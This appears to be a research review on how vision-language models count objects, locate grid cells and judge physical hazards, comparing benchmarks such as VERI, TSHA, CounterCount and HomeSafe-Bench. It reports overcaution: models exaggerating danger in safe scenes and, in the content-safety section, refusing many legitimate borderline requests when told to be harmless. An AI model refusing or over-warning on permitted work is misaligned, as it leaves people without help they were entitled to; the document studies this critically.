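One failure shows the problem in numbers. The task was to count the enclosed regions in a net of strands joined by beads, lying on cobblestones. For a connected net whose strands don't cross between beads, there is a formula:

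regions = strands − beads + 1

The net had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The GPT-5.5 agent used the correct formula, but its program confused parts of the net with cracks between the stones and found only 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. In a hedge maze, the Fable or Opus agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the resulting route even though it had an image with the route drawn on it.

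People would notice such a mistake by glancing at the image. The agents averaged 18 to 26 image operations per puzzle, so they had many chances to do the same. This counts against the idea that the models only need to look again. A second look helps only if it is accurate enough to expose the first mistake, and an image encoder that loses track of a strand may lose it every time. ActiveVision can't distinguish a model that doesn't look again from one that looks again and misreads the image.

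### Locating squares and symbols

A much simpler test has no tangles or realistic textures. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) made fifteen 15×15 grids and, in early 2026, asked three chatbots to transcribe which cells were filled. One version showed filled cells as # and empty cells as dots, and the other used black and white squares. Both versions were images, so the chatbots had to read the # symbols and dots from pixels too.

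Levental scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall, here for filled cells instead of dangerous scenes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1 with symbols | F1 with squares | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 53.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 34.1 |

The results for squares are even worse than they look. On average, about 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so marking every cell as filled, without looking at the grid, would give an F1 of about 42%, which is better than all three chatbots. Leaving every cell empty would get about 73% of the cells right, the same as Gemini. Gemini did better on the five sparsest grids, where its F1 for squares averaged 68%. It could locate isolated squares fairly well, but not squares on fuller grids.

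Levental suggests that the models locate things much better when they can read them as text. A model that recognizes a row of symbols can copy it in order, one symbol at a time. Touching black squares merge into a blob, so the model has to work out where each cell begins. But missing borders can't be the main reason the squares are harder to locate, because adding gridlines raised Claude's F1 only to 32.6%.

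Adding a small 0 or 1 inside each square further supported the idea. On the three grids tested this way, Claude's F1 rose to about 80% and Gemini's to 86%, while ChatGPT's reached 51%. Levental says the labels made ChatGPT worse, but the paper's figure for plain squares on the same grids is about 39%, so the labels seem to have helped ChatGPT too, though less.

The study was small, with one trial per condition, and the consumer apps may have compressed the pictures. But compression would affect both versions, and the gap between them is very large. That gap is a reason to be careful about assuming that good scores on screenshots, forms and labeled charts, where text marks the positions, will carry over to things like the edge of a stove, which has no text on it.

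### The pull of the usual number

Models can also miscount because they expect the usual number of parts. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 14 open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off.

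Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open-weight Gemma 4 31B at 64.6%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. (The human answer was the majority vote of 25 people for each picture, so one person alone would probably do a little worse.)

On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual number of parts. If the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would be spread over many numbers. Models gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of those with parts added. The higher rate for missing parts is a concern for safety, where the problem is often a missing guard or rail, though Alzahrani and colleagues tested animals, vehicles and other familiar things rather than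 hazards.

The pull seems to come from recognizing the object in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been edited. Turning on reasoning in four open-weight models added 3.8 points. None of these changes came close to closing the gap with people. The study didn't test closed models with reasoning, which might do better.

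### The right count inside the model

A model can answer wrongly even when its internal representations contain the correct information. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for the correct count inside four small open-weight models. The pictures showed one to nine objects on a white background. Most types of probe recovered the count with an F1 above 80%, and on Qwen3-VL-8B they were nearly perfect. But Qwen3-VL-8B's own answers were correct 67 to 92% of the time, depending on the picture set, and InternVL2-1B's were correct less than 30% of the time.

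A probe might find information that the model never uses. To check this, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the internal state of InternVL2-1B while it was answering. Let *x* be the vector at one layer for the last token of the prompt, and let *w*₍c₎ be the weights that the probe uses to recognize the count *c*. They replaced *x* with

*x* + α · RMS(*x*) · *d*

where *d* is the difference *w*₍correct₎ − *w*₍answered₎, scaled to length one. RMS(*x*) is the typical size of the numbers in *x*, and α sets the strength of the push. On pictures of objects with different colors and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushes in random directions didn't help and often did harm.

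So the direction that the probe found does affect the answer, which is good evidence about how the model works. But this method can't be used to fix the model, because the experimenters had to know the correct count to calculate *d*.

Their practical method uses another probe to predict when an answer is wrong, then tells the model it made a mistake and asks again. The largest improvement was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B. Asking that model again every time worked slightly better on the same pictures, so the probe wasn't responsible for the gain. The probe was more useful with InternVL2-1B, where asking again every time sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

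Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, separated counting into three stages: registering each object, sensing the quantity and naming the number. They trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. It counted perfectly within those limits. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to zero, even though its text training had covered the names of the numbers up to 99.

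The stones were still there inside the model. A probe checked the vector *z* for each position on the board and returned 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results,

*N* = *f*(*z*₁) + *f*(*z*₂) + … + *f*(*z*₃₆₁)

gave the correct count for boards with up to 120 stones. This sum alone proves only that the model registered each stone, since the researchers did the adding. But the model could also tell whether a board with, say, 75 stones matched a list of 75 characters. It was right more than 70% of the time for boards with 50 to 99 stones, when guessing would give 50%. Pang and colleagues conclude that the failure is in naming the number, and report that the same stage causes most of the trouble in Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized model.

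These findings seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' view that fine detail gets lost, but the difference may come from the pictures. Pang and colleagues made each stone exactly the size of one image patch, and El-Shangiti and colleagues used a few separate objects on a white background. Such pictures are about as easy as possible for an image encoder. Neither study tested whether the encoder preserves the path of one rope through a tangle. A probe can recover the number of stones in neat rows, but the encoding may not contain the number of people who overlap in a crowded workshop. Better training on naming numbers could therefore fix errors in reporting a count that the encoder has captured, without fixing errors caused by lost detail.

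### People within reach of a machine

Suppose a photograph shows five people around a robot arm in a workshop, two of them close enough for the arm to hit. Someone asks a chatbot how many people are within the arm's reach.

The model has to find all five people, including one half hidden behind a pillar. It also has to locate the base of the arm and estimate the arm's reach, which nothing in the picture marks. Then it has to compare each person's distance from the base with that reach, which requires judging depth from a flat picture, and count the people within reach. To tell whether the arm is moving, the model needs a second picture to compare with the first. To tell whether the arm has power, it may have to trace a cable across the floor.

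Small errors add up. If the model places each person correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will place all five correctly only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). But a warning doesn't require the exact count. If the model answered "three" instead of "two", someone would still stop the machine, and the model would miss both people only 0.25% of the time (0.05²).

The errors probably wouldn't be independent. A model that underestimates the arm's reach could place both people outside it and answer "none". An exact-match benchmark scores "three" and "none" as equally wrong, so even a reliable counting score wouldn't measure how often the model misses people within the arm's reach, which is the mistake that could get them hurt.

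## Can models tell a dangerous scene from one that only looks dangerous?

A model can also make the opposite mistake and report danger where there is none, as people sometimes do. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on screens. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) uses these incidents to introduce VERI, a dataset that pairs emergencies with safe lookalikes.

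### One hundred emergencies and their lookalikes

VERI has 100 pairs of pictures: 35 about accidents and unsafe behavior, 33 about medical emergencies and 32 about natural disasters. One pair shows a person who needs CPR and a class practicing it on a mannequin. Two researchers wrote prompts for GPT-4o, which generated the pictures. They and a third person then checked that the emergency clearly required help, that the safe scene was clearly safe, and that the two looked alike. Whenever someone disagreed, they edited the picture and checked it again, and the average pair took more than five rounds.

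By the last round, the checkers knew what each picture was supposed to show. Choi and colleagues don't report a score for people seeing the pictures for the first time, so we don't know how many of the safe scenes would fool people too.

They asked 17 models, "Does the situation in this image appear dangerous or safe?" Each model had to choose one and give a short reason. If a model correctly recognized an emergency, they then asked it what the response should be. Fourteen of the models were open-weight and three were closed, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

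Recall ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, but precision ranged only from 0.51 to 0.72. The table shows the three closed models and four of the open-weight ones.

| Model | Recall | Precision | False alarms on 100 safe pictures | Advice score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.645 | 54 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.97 | 0.640 | 54 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.580 | 66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.90 | 0.652 | 48 | 0.70 |
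| InternVL3 8B | 0.80 | 0.721 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3.5-vision 4B | 0.70 | 0.620 | 43 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.00 | 0.510 | 96 | 0.46 |

The text of the paper gives much lower false alarm rates for the closed models: 38% for GPT-4o, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These don't match the paper's own table of results. GPT-4o called 98 of the 100 emergencies dangerous, and those 98 made up 64.5% of its warnings. It must therefore have given 98 / 0.645 ≈ 152 warnings, and 152 − 98 = 54 of them were about safe pictures. With 100 safe pictures, that is a false alarm rate of 54%. The same arithmetic gives about 55% for Gemini and 66% for Claude. An appendix that counts each model's errors lists 54, 54 and 66, so the higher rates are almost certainly the right ones. (The 42% for Claude happens to be the share of its warnings that were false, which is a different rate. That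 doesn't explain the other two figures, though.)

Across all 17 models, the appendix's counts add up to 1,035 false alarms in 1,700 answers about safe pictures, or 61%. Most models could still partly distinguish emergencies from lookalikes. GPT-4o called 98% of the emergencies and 54% of the lookalikes dangerous, so it must have judged both pictures correctly in 44 to 46 of the 100 pairs. The smallest Qwen model called nearly everything dangerous, so its perfect recall is little evidence that it can tell them apart. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen's precision rose with size, but InternVL3's was highest at 8 billion parameters, with lower figures at 2 and 14 billion.

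Generated pictures may contain oddities that confuse a model, so Choi and colleagues also searched the web for real photographs. They found 25 pairs, only one of them medical, and tested four models. Recall ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 and precision from 0.57 to 0.68, much the same as with the generated pictures. The implied false alarm rates are 44% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude 4 Sonnet, though with only 25 safe photographs, one answer changes the rate by four percentage points. The similar results on real photographs make it unlikely that the false alarms come mainly from image generation.

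The advice scores followed a different pattern. Within each family of open-weight models, the larger ones generally gave better advice, and two of the closed models did best. In one weak answer, about a child playing with a hot kettle, the model advised checking that the kettle was plugged in properly. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a reference response and a caption of the picture. People checked 400 of the scores and mostly agreed with them. But each model was scored only on emergencies it had recognized. Nobody scored the advice that models would give about the safe scenes, where good emergency advice would be wrong, as it would be if someone watching a fireplace video were told how to respond to a house fire.

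### How many of the alarms would be real

In VERI, half the pictures show emergencies. A camera in a kitchen or a warehouse would see far fewer. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of scenes that are true emergencies, then

share of alarms that are real = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is an emergency and that the model has GPT-4o's recall of 0.98. Among 100,000 scenes there are 100 emergencies, and the model catches 98 of them. The other 99,900 scenes are safe, and the number of false alarms depends on *f*:

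| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 98 | 53,946 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 98 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 100 | 50% |

At GPT-4o's false alarm rate on VERI, someone would have to check about 550 false alarms for every real one. Even a model that was wrong about only one safe scene in 100 would give ten false alarms for every real one. When emergencies are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate and would hardly change if recall rose from 0.98 to 1.00.

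But the 54% false alarm rate doesn't apply to ordinary scenes. Three people refined VERI's safe pictures until they resembled emergencies, and most scenes a camera records look nothing like one. If one safe scene in 100 were as deceptive as VERI's, and the model raised no false alarms on the other 99, its overall false alarm rate would be 0.54%, and about 15% of its alarms would be real.

VERI contains no random sample of ordinary scenes, so we can't use it to estimate how often models raise false alarms about them. The rate is probably not zero. LLaVA-Next 7B classified a scene of a man harvesting carrots as dangerous, partly because the soil might collapse and bury him. Long household videos in which little happens are better for measuring this kind of false alarm.

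### Misseeing and misjudging

A model may raise a false alarm because it misreads the picture or because it reads the picture correctly and exaggerates the danger. Choi and colleagues sorted the false alarms into these two groups, which they call visual misinterpretation and contextual overinterpretation. Overinterpretation accounted for 88 to 98% of false alarms, depending on the model. A typical example is a warning that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard.

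All 17 models judged the same seven safe scenes dangerous, which the paper attributes mostly to misreading the images. One scene showed a thunderstorm on the screen of a drive-in theater, and another showed a pedestrian looking at a poster of a flood. Models also mistook ketchup for blood and mannequins for people. Asking whether the situation "appears" dangerous may have contributed a little, since a storm on a big screen does appear dangerous in a sense.

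The sorting isn't very dependable. The paper reports no misreadings among the natural disasters, even though the storm and the flood seem to belong in that category. One of its examples of exaggerated danger pairs a picture of a card trick with a warning about colliding bumper cars, so either the paper printed the wrong answer or the model completely misread the picture. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its answer.

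In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) removed the workers from photographs of construction sites and pasted one worker back in, either close to an excavator or well clear of it. This produced 355 pairs of images in which only the worker's position differed. Zhou then asked two small open-weight models whether the worker was close enough for the excavator to hit, and they had to answer HAZARD or SAFE.

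Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 85% of the near pictures and 74% of the far ones. Even in the quarter of far pictures with the greatest distances, it did so for 66%. InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD for every picture.

To find out why, Zhou compared the models' average scores with no worker, a far worker and a near worker. The score measures how strongly the model favors HAZARD over SAFE, and a score of zero means it favors neither.

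| Picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Excavator, no worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 8.03 |
| Worker close | 1.31 | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, enough to change the average picture from SAFE to HAZARD. Moving the worker into danger added only 0.62. The worker's presence alongside the excavator therefore affected the score 2.4 times as much as the distance between them, although the distance is what makes the scene dangerous. For InternVL, even an excavator with nobody near it was enough to make the average picture a HAZARD.

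The models had some information about the distance. Zhou trained a probe on each model's internal state to tell near pictures from far ones. Given one near and one far picture from scenes the probe hadn't been trained on, Qwen's probe ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen's own answer scores. For InternVL, the figures were 91% and 63%. This resembles the counting experiments in which a model's internal state contained the right number but its answer was wrong.

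Zhou concludes that the false alarms come mainly from the model's decision, not from poor vision. That is a fair reading of the edited pictures, but the evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. On 140 unedited photographs, half of them showing a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes and 62 of the 70 safe ones. The probe did no better than chance on these photographs. It may have learned something specific to pasted workers, or the model may not represent distance well in cluttered scenes with several people. Poor vision could therefore still cause many of the false alarms in real photographs.

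### Unusual scenes that are harmless

A model that can only answer yes or no about danger has no good way to report that a scene is strange but harmless. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for separate labels for hazards and anomalies (things that are out of place, dangerous or not). A scene counted as hazardous only if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate physical harm to people or put property in significant danger.

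The two labels divide the dataset's 610 generated images into four classes: 213 safe, 113 only anomalous, 111 only hazardous and 173 both. The researchers, who weren't safety experts, labeled the images separately, discussed their disagreements, and dropped any image they couldn't agree on. For the test, they used equal numbers from each class, so half the images were hazardous.

Six models classified these images with three kinds of prompt, all of which contained the definitions. The zero-shot prompt added brief instructions to look for sources of harm and for irregularities. The chain-of-thought prompt led the model through the hazard and anomaly questions one at a time before its final answer. The few-shot prompt gave four worked examples, one from each class. Each cell below shows precision and then recall for hazards.

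| Model | Instructions only | Step by step | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 0.62 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.79 |

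Step-by-step prompting gave every model its highest recall, perhaps because a model that has to list everything that could cause harm will usually find something. The examples gave every model its highest precision and its lowest recall.

The models did worse on anomalies. Precision for these never exceeded 0.70, and recall ranged from 0.39 to 0.97 depending on the model and the prompt. Even the best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with four examples, got 23% of its labels wrong. The researchers also had more trouble agreeing on anomalies, so part of the problem may be that "unusual" is vague.

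Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake strangeness for danger. That may well be true, but these figures don't establish it, because they show only how many harmless scenes a model called hazardous, not whether those scenes were anomalous or plain safe. A table of which classes the models confused with which would show this.

The study also replaced each image with a paragraph-long caption. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the captions without being told what they were for, and the researchers checked that they were accurate and detailed enough to justify a label. They expected the captions to improve results, because a model with a good description no longer has to extract the facts from the picture.

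Instead, the F1 score for anomalies fell in 16 of the 17 comparisons that the paper's results allow. For hazards, it fell in nine, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. With instructions only, GPT-4.1's precision for hazards was 0.75 from captions and 0.69 from images, so even with the scene described for it, about a quarter of the hazards it reported were false alarms. That points to a problem with judgment, or with labels on which reasonable people would differ.

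The problem could still be with vision, because a caption can be accurate and still omit the detail that matters. "A pot on a stove" is true whichever way the handle points. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) got better results from text than from images, but its text spelled out the objects and the relations between them.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

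The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to tell the model to use a stricter standard for danger. Choi and colleagues told four models to choose "dangerous" only if there was "a clear and immediate risk requiring action". Precision rose and recall fell in all four, so the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies.

The paper also tests different cut-offs on the probability that a model assigned to "dangerous", instead of using the model's answer. It reports that false alarms remained dominant even at the cut-off with the best F1, but its figures for InternVL3 8B and Phi-3.5-vision show more missed emergencies than false alarms. At that cut-off, InternVL3 8B had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.63, which works out to about 18 false alarms and 37 missed emergencies per 100 pictures of each kind. For Phi-3.5-vision it was about 24 and 29. A different cut-off can therefore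 reverse the bias toward warning, at least in these two models, but the model then misses more emergencies.

A better prompt can sometimes improve accuracy. Indukuri and colleagues ran their prompts on VERI's pictures, counting the answer "anomalous" as safe and "anomalous and hazardous" as dangerous. The prompt with instructions but no examples was significantly more accurate than the original yes-or-no question (*p* = 0.0022). The option to call a scene strange but harmless may have helped, but the new prompt also defined a hazard as something that would cause immediate harm, and the experiment didn't test the two changes separately. The prompt with four examples, which had the best precision on the team's own images, did poorly on VERI, so a prompt tuned on one set of pictures may not work on another.

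Zhou also used the probe to correct the model, pushing its internal state away from HAZARD when the probe classified a worker as far away. This raised the share of far pictures that Qwen cleared from 36% to 58% at the same recall, which moving the cut-off couldn't do. The result shows that false alarms can be reduced without missing more hazards, but the method isn't ready for a building site because the probe failed on unedited photographs.

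Where the two do conflict, the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability of danger, a warning is worth giving when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should warn whenever the probability of danger is above one in 1,000. Most of its warnings could then be false, and the threshold would still be right.

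In the table of prompts, going from instructions to worked examples reduced GPT-4.1's false alarms from about 43 to 23 per 100 harmless images, but raised its misses from 5 to 10 per 100 hazardous ones. If these rates held in a place where one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, the prompt with worked examples would prevent about 4,000 false alarms for each additional hazard it missed. If someone can dismiss a false alarm with a two-second glance, dismissing 4,000 would take a little over two hours, which could be worthwhile to prevent a serious injury. If each one sends out a fire crew, the total cost would be at least $4 million, based on the $1,000 to $2,500 per incident that Choi and colleagues cite.

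Someone who photographs a smoking pan and asks whether it is dangerous already has a reason to worry, so the base rate of danger among such questions is probably much higher than one in 1,000. Checking the pan takes only a moment, so over-warning is usually the right choice. Indukuri and colleagues prefer false alarms to misses because misses are more likely to affect safety. This is true of a single picture, but when a camera runs all day, false alarms accumulate over months, and people who have checked hundreds of them may stop checking. They could then miss real hazards despite the model's high recall.

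### When the words change the meaning of the picture

In chatbot research, "safety" can also mean content safety, which is about whether a request or an answer is harmful, for example because it promotes violence or helps with fraud. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested content safety with 8,187 pairs of a real image and a short text. Its 15 categories include hate speech, self-harm, weapons and sexual material. None covers physical hazards in a scene, so a photograph of a smoking pan with the question "What's for dinner?" would count as safe.

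The study is still useful here because it separates understanding an image and a text individually from understanding them together. A photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and so is the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Together they may be a sign that someone is thinking of suicide. Both people and models rated each image alone, each text alone and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe.

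When the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, models labeled about 90% of the combinations correctly. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the wrong answers about combinations, the model had correctly rated the image alone and the text alone. Palaskar and colleagues attribute these errors to a failure to combine the two.

A hazard can similarly depend on a combination, such as a towel on a lit burner. A model could plausibly recognize both the towel and the burner but miss the danger, though we can't infer how often from the 34% figure, because it comes from a different task. Zhou's models made nearly the opposite mistake by treating the combination as dangerous however the objects were arranged.

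Instructions also changed the balance between refusing too much and refusing too little in content safety. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of the unsafe requests, but also 62% of the borderline ones, which mention a sensitive topic for a legitimate reason and should be answered. When told to be helpful, it refused only 10% of the borderline requests, but also only 54% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2.5-VL 32B didn't show this tradeoff. It did worse on both counts when told to be helpful, refusing more of the borderline requests (31% instead of 23%) and fewer of the unsafe ones (58% instead of 71%).

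Training models on contrasting pairs may work better than giving them instructions. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) provides 10,115 such pairs, in which the text stays the same and the image determines whether the request is safe. It also deals with content safety. A similar set for physical hazards would need thousands of pairs like the two pictures of the pot, and each of VERI's 100 pairs took more than five rounds of checking.

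## Which hazards do models miss in homes, laboratories and workplaces, and do they notice in time?

Each VERI picture tests one danger. A real room may contain several, and some, such as a chemical bottle on the wrong shelf, are easy to miss without training. Many dangers also develop over a few seconds, so a model has to recognize them soon enough for someone to act.

### Several hazards in one room

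In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on indoor hazards such as loose cables, wet floors and unattended stoves. Of the 1,707 questions in their test, 1,000 are about 500 still images from existing datasets, home videos on the internet, image generators and volunteers' cameras. Each image has a yes-or-no question about whether the scene contains a hazard and a multiple-choice question with four possible descriptions.

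The other 707 questions are open-ended. They use 400 videos from OpenAI's generator Sora and 307 panoramas from a Tencent model, all with several hazards at once. The model has to name the most important hazards and explain what harm they could cause. GPT-4o grades these answers:

open-ended score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.2 × conciseness + 0.1 × coherence

The overall score gives the open-ended questions the same weight as the other two kinds together.

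| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 26B | 85.3 | 91.3 | 73.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7 | 91.4 | 74.0 | 80.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.6 | 86.8 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 86.6 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 71.4 | 63.0 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 55.0 | 78.3 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.3 | 56.3 | 37.7 | 39.8 |

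Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score is misleading. Its open-ended answers were nearly the best in the test, but it got only 34% of the yes-or-no questions right, and random guessing would get about half. Poor vision can't easily explain both results. Gemini may have called almost every room hazardous, which would give this score if about two thirds of the rooms were safe, or the scoring program may have failed to recognize how it phrased its answers. The published averages don't show which explanation is correct.

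The test also covers some hazards much better than others. Of the 12,720 hazards Yu and colleagues counted, 59% are electrical hazards or slips, trips and falls. Only 0.6% are in the category for children and other vulnerable people, so a model could do well overall and still be bad at spotting hazards to toddlers.

The open-ended questions also don't cover what to do about a hazard. People and models can disagree about this even when they have spotted the same thing. If there are scissors within a child's reach, people mostly suggest taking them away, while models are more inclined to recommend close supervision.

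### What training on hazards improved

Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train five open-weight models on about 65,000 further questions. In this method, the model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. All five improved, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B improved the most, from 64.2 to 82.5 points.

Much of this gain came from the multiple-choice questions, where the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 96%. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4o's grades rose by 10.4 points, but human raters saw an improvement of only 2.4 points. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, human raters saw an improvement of only 0.6 points.

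After training, the 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM got 99.8% of the multiple-choice questions right. Such a small model is unlikely to have become nearly perfect at judging rooms. GPT-4o helped write the correct and incorrect options for both training and testing, so the trained models may have learned how GPT-4o tends to write correct options, much as the text-only "super-guesser" learned to answer questions about X-rays. Running the trained models without the images would test this.

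The training and test data may also overlap. The paper says the panoramas were reserved for the test, but it lists 307 panoramas in the training data and 307 in the test. If these are the same pictures, 18% of the test questions were also used for training.

### Laboratories

*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* tests the more specialized skill of spotting laboratory hazards. Its 1,207 generated images show several types of laboratory from above, as a security camera would. About 37% contain a definite hazard, such as a chemical spill or a worker without eye protection. The table gives precision and then recall for three of the seven models, which received only the image.

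| Laboratory | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.81 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
| Chemistry | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.58 |
| Cryogenic liquids | 0.90 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.29 |
| Physics | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| General | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.45 | 0.97 / 0.47 |
| All | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.52 |

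Claude and Qwen gave very few false alarms but missed about half of the hazards, the opposite of the mistake most models made on VERI. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to report only definite, visible safety failures and not to assume hazards from general laboratory risks. Stricter instructions also led to more misses on VERI. But the pictures also differ, and a torn glove seen from the ceiling is harder to notice than most of VERI's emergencies.

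The models also had to say how many hazards each image contained. Gemini 3 Pro's count was off by 0.17 on average in physics laboratories and by 0.72 in those with cryogenic liquids (very cold liquids such as liquid nitrogen). The physics images contain fewer hazards, so a small error there is weaker evidence of skill. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which didn't recognize a single hazard, was off by only 0.28 in physics, compared with 0.85 for cryogenic liquids. Gemini's error was 39% smaller than LLaVA-NeXT's in physics and 15% smaller for cryogenic liquids.

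### Describing the scene before judging it

To make the laboratory images, GPT-5 first turned descriptions of laboratory scenarios into scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene, their condition and their relations to each other. One entry might be that a bottle of ether is in a glass container, and another that the container is on a shelf near a sunny window. An image generator then turned the scene graphs into pictures.

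The models did much better when they received the list instead of the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall rose from 0.47 to 0.95, with a precision of 0.92. The paper concludes that the models' safety knowledge is sufficient but that they have trouble extracting the relations between objects from pixels.

That is probably true, but the comparison overstates it. GPT-5 had instructions to include only the key objects and to represent the hazardous conditions in the scenario, so a model that reads the list doesn't have to search a cluttered room for the objects that matter.

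Extra information in the list could also make the results worse. In one version, the list included each object's inherent risks, such as "flammable" or "breakable". Adding these notes lowered Llama 3.2 11B's precision from 0.86 to 0.64 and Mistral Medium 3's from 0.88 to 0.68, but hardly changed Gemini 3 Pro's. A closed bottle of ether on the correct shelf is flammable but not a hazard, and the Llama and Mistral models seem to have confused inherent risks with actual hazards.

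Nobody will supply such a list in a working laboratory, so the study also asked models to write their own from the picture before judging it. Claude's misses fell from 53 to 32 per 100 hazardous images (a recall of 0.68), but its false alarms rose from about 2 to 15 per 100 safe images, which lowered its precision to 0.73. Gemini 3 Pro's misses fell from 14 to 10, and its false alarms rose from about 8 to 13. Step-by-step prompts had a similar effect in Indukuri and colleagues' tests.

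Training avoided most of this tradeoff. It rewarded small models for writing a scene graph and then reaching the correct verdict, and taught them to attend to the relevant part of the image. On generated images, the recall of Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.22 to 0.69, while its precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. On 21 real photographs, it went from recognizing 1 of 13 hazards to 7, with no false alarms on the 8 safe scenes. These results are encouraging, but 21 photographs are very few, and most show a single obvious violation.

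### When a warning comes too early or too late

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models warn in time. It uses 438 videos of robots doing something unsafe at home, such as putting a sealed container in a microwave. Some videos come from Google's video generator Veo 3.1 and the rest from a physics simulator.

Annotators marked the moment when the robot's action first heads toward danger (the onset), the moment after which harm is very likely (the point of no return) and the moment when the harm occurs (the impact). The deadline for a warning is 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. A model's score depends on when it warns:

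| Time of the warning | Points |
|---|---|
| Before the onset | 0 |
| From the onset to the deadline | 100 |
| From the deadline to the point of no return | 50 |
| From the point of no return to the impact | 25 |
| After the impact, or never | 0 |

The values of 50 and 25 are inferred from the paper's totals, which they reproduce. In one video, a robot knocks over a chair, and the point of no return is at 4.4 seconds. If the robot was already heading for the chair, a warning at 4.1 seconds would score 100 points and one at 4.3 seconds would score 50.

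The final score is the average over all the videos. InternVL3.5 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest, ahead of GPT-5.1.

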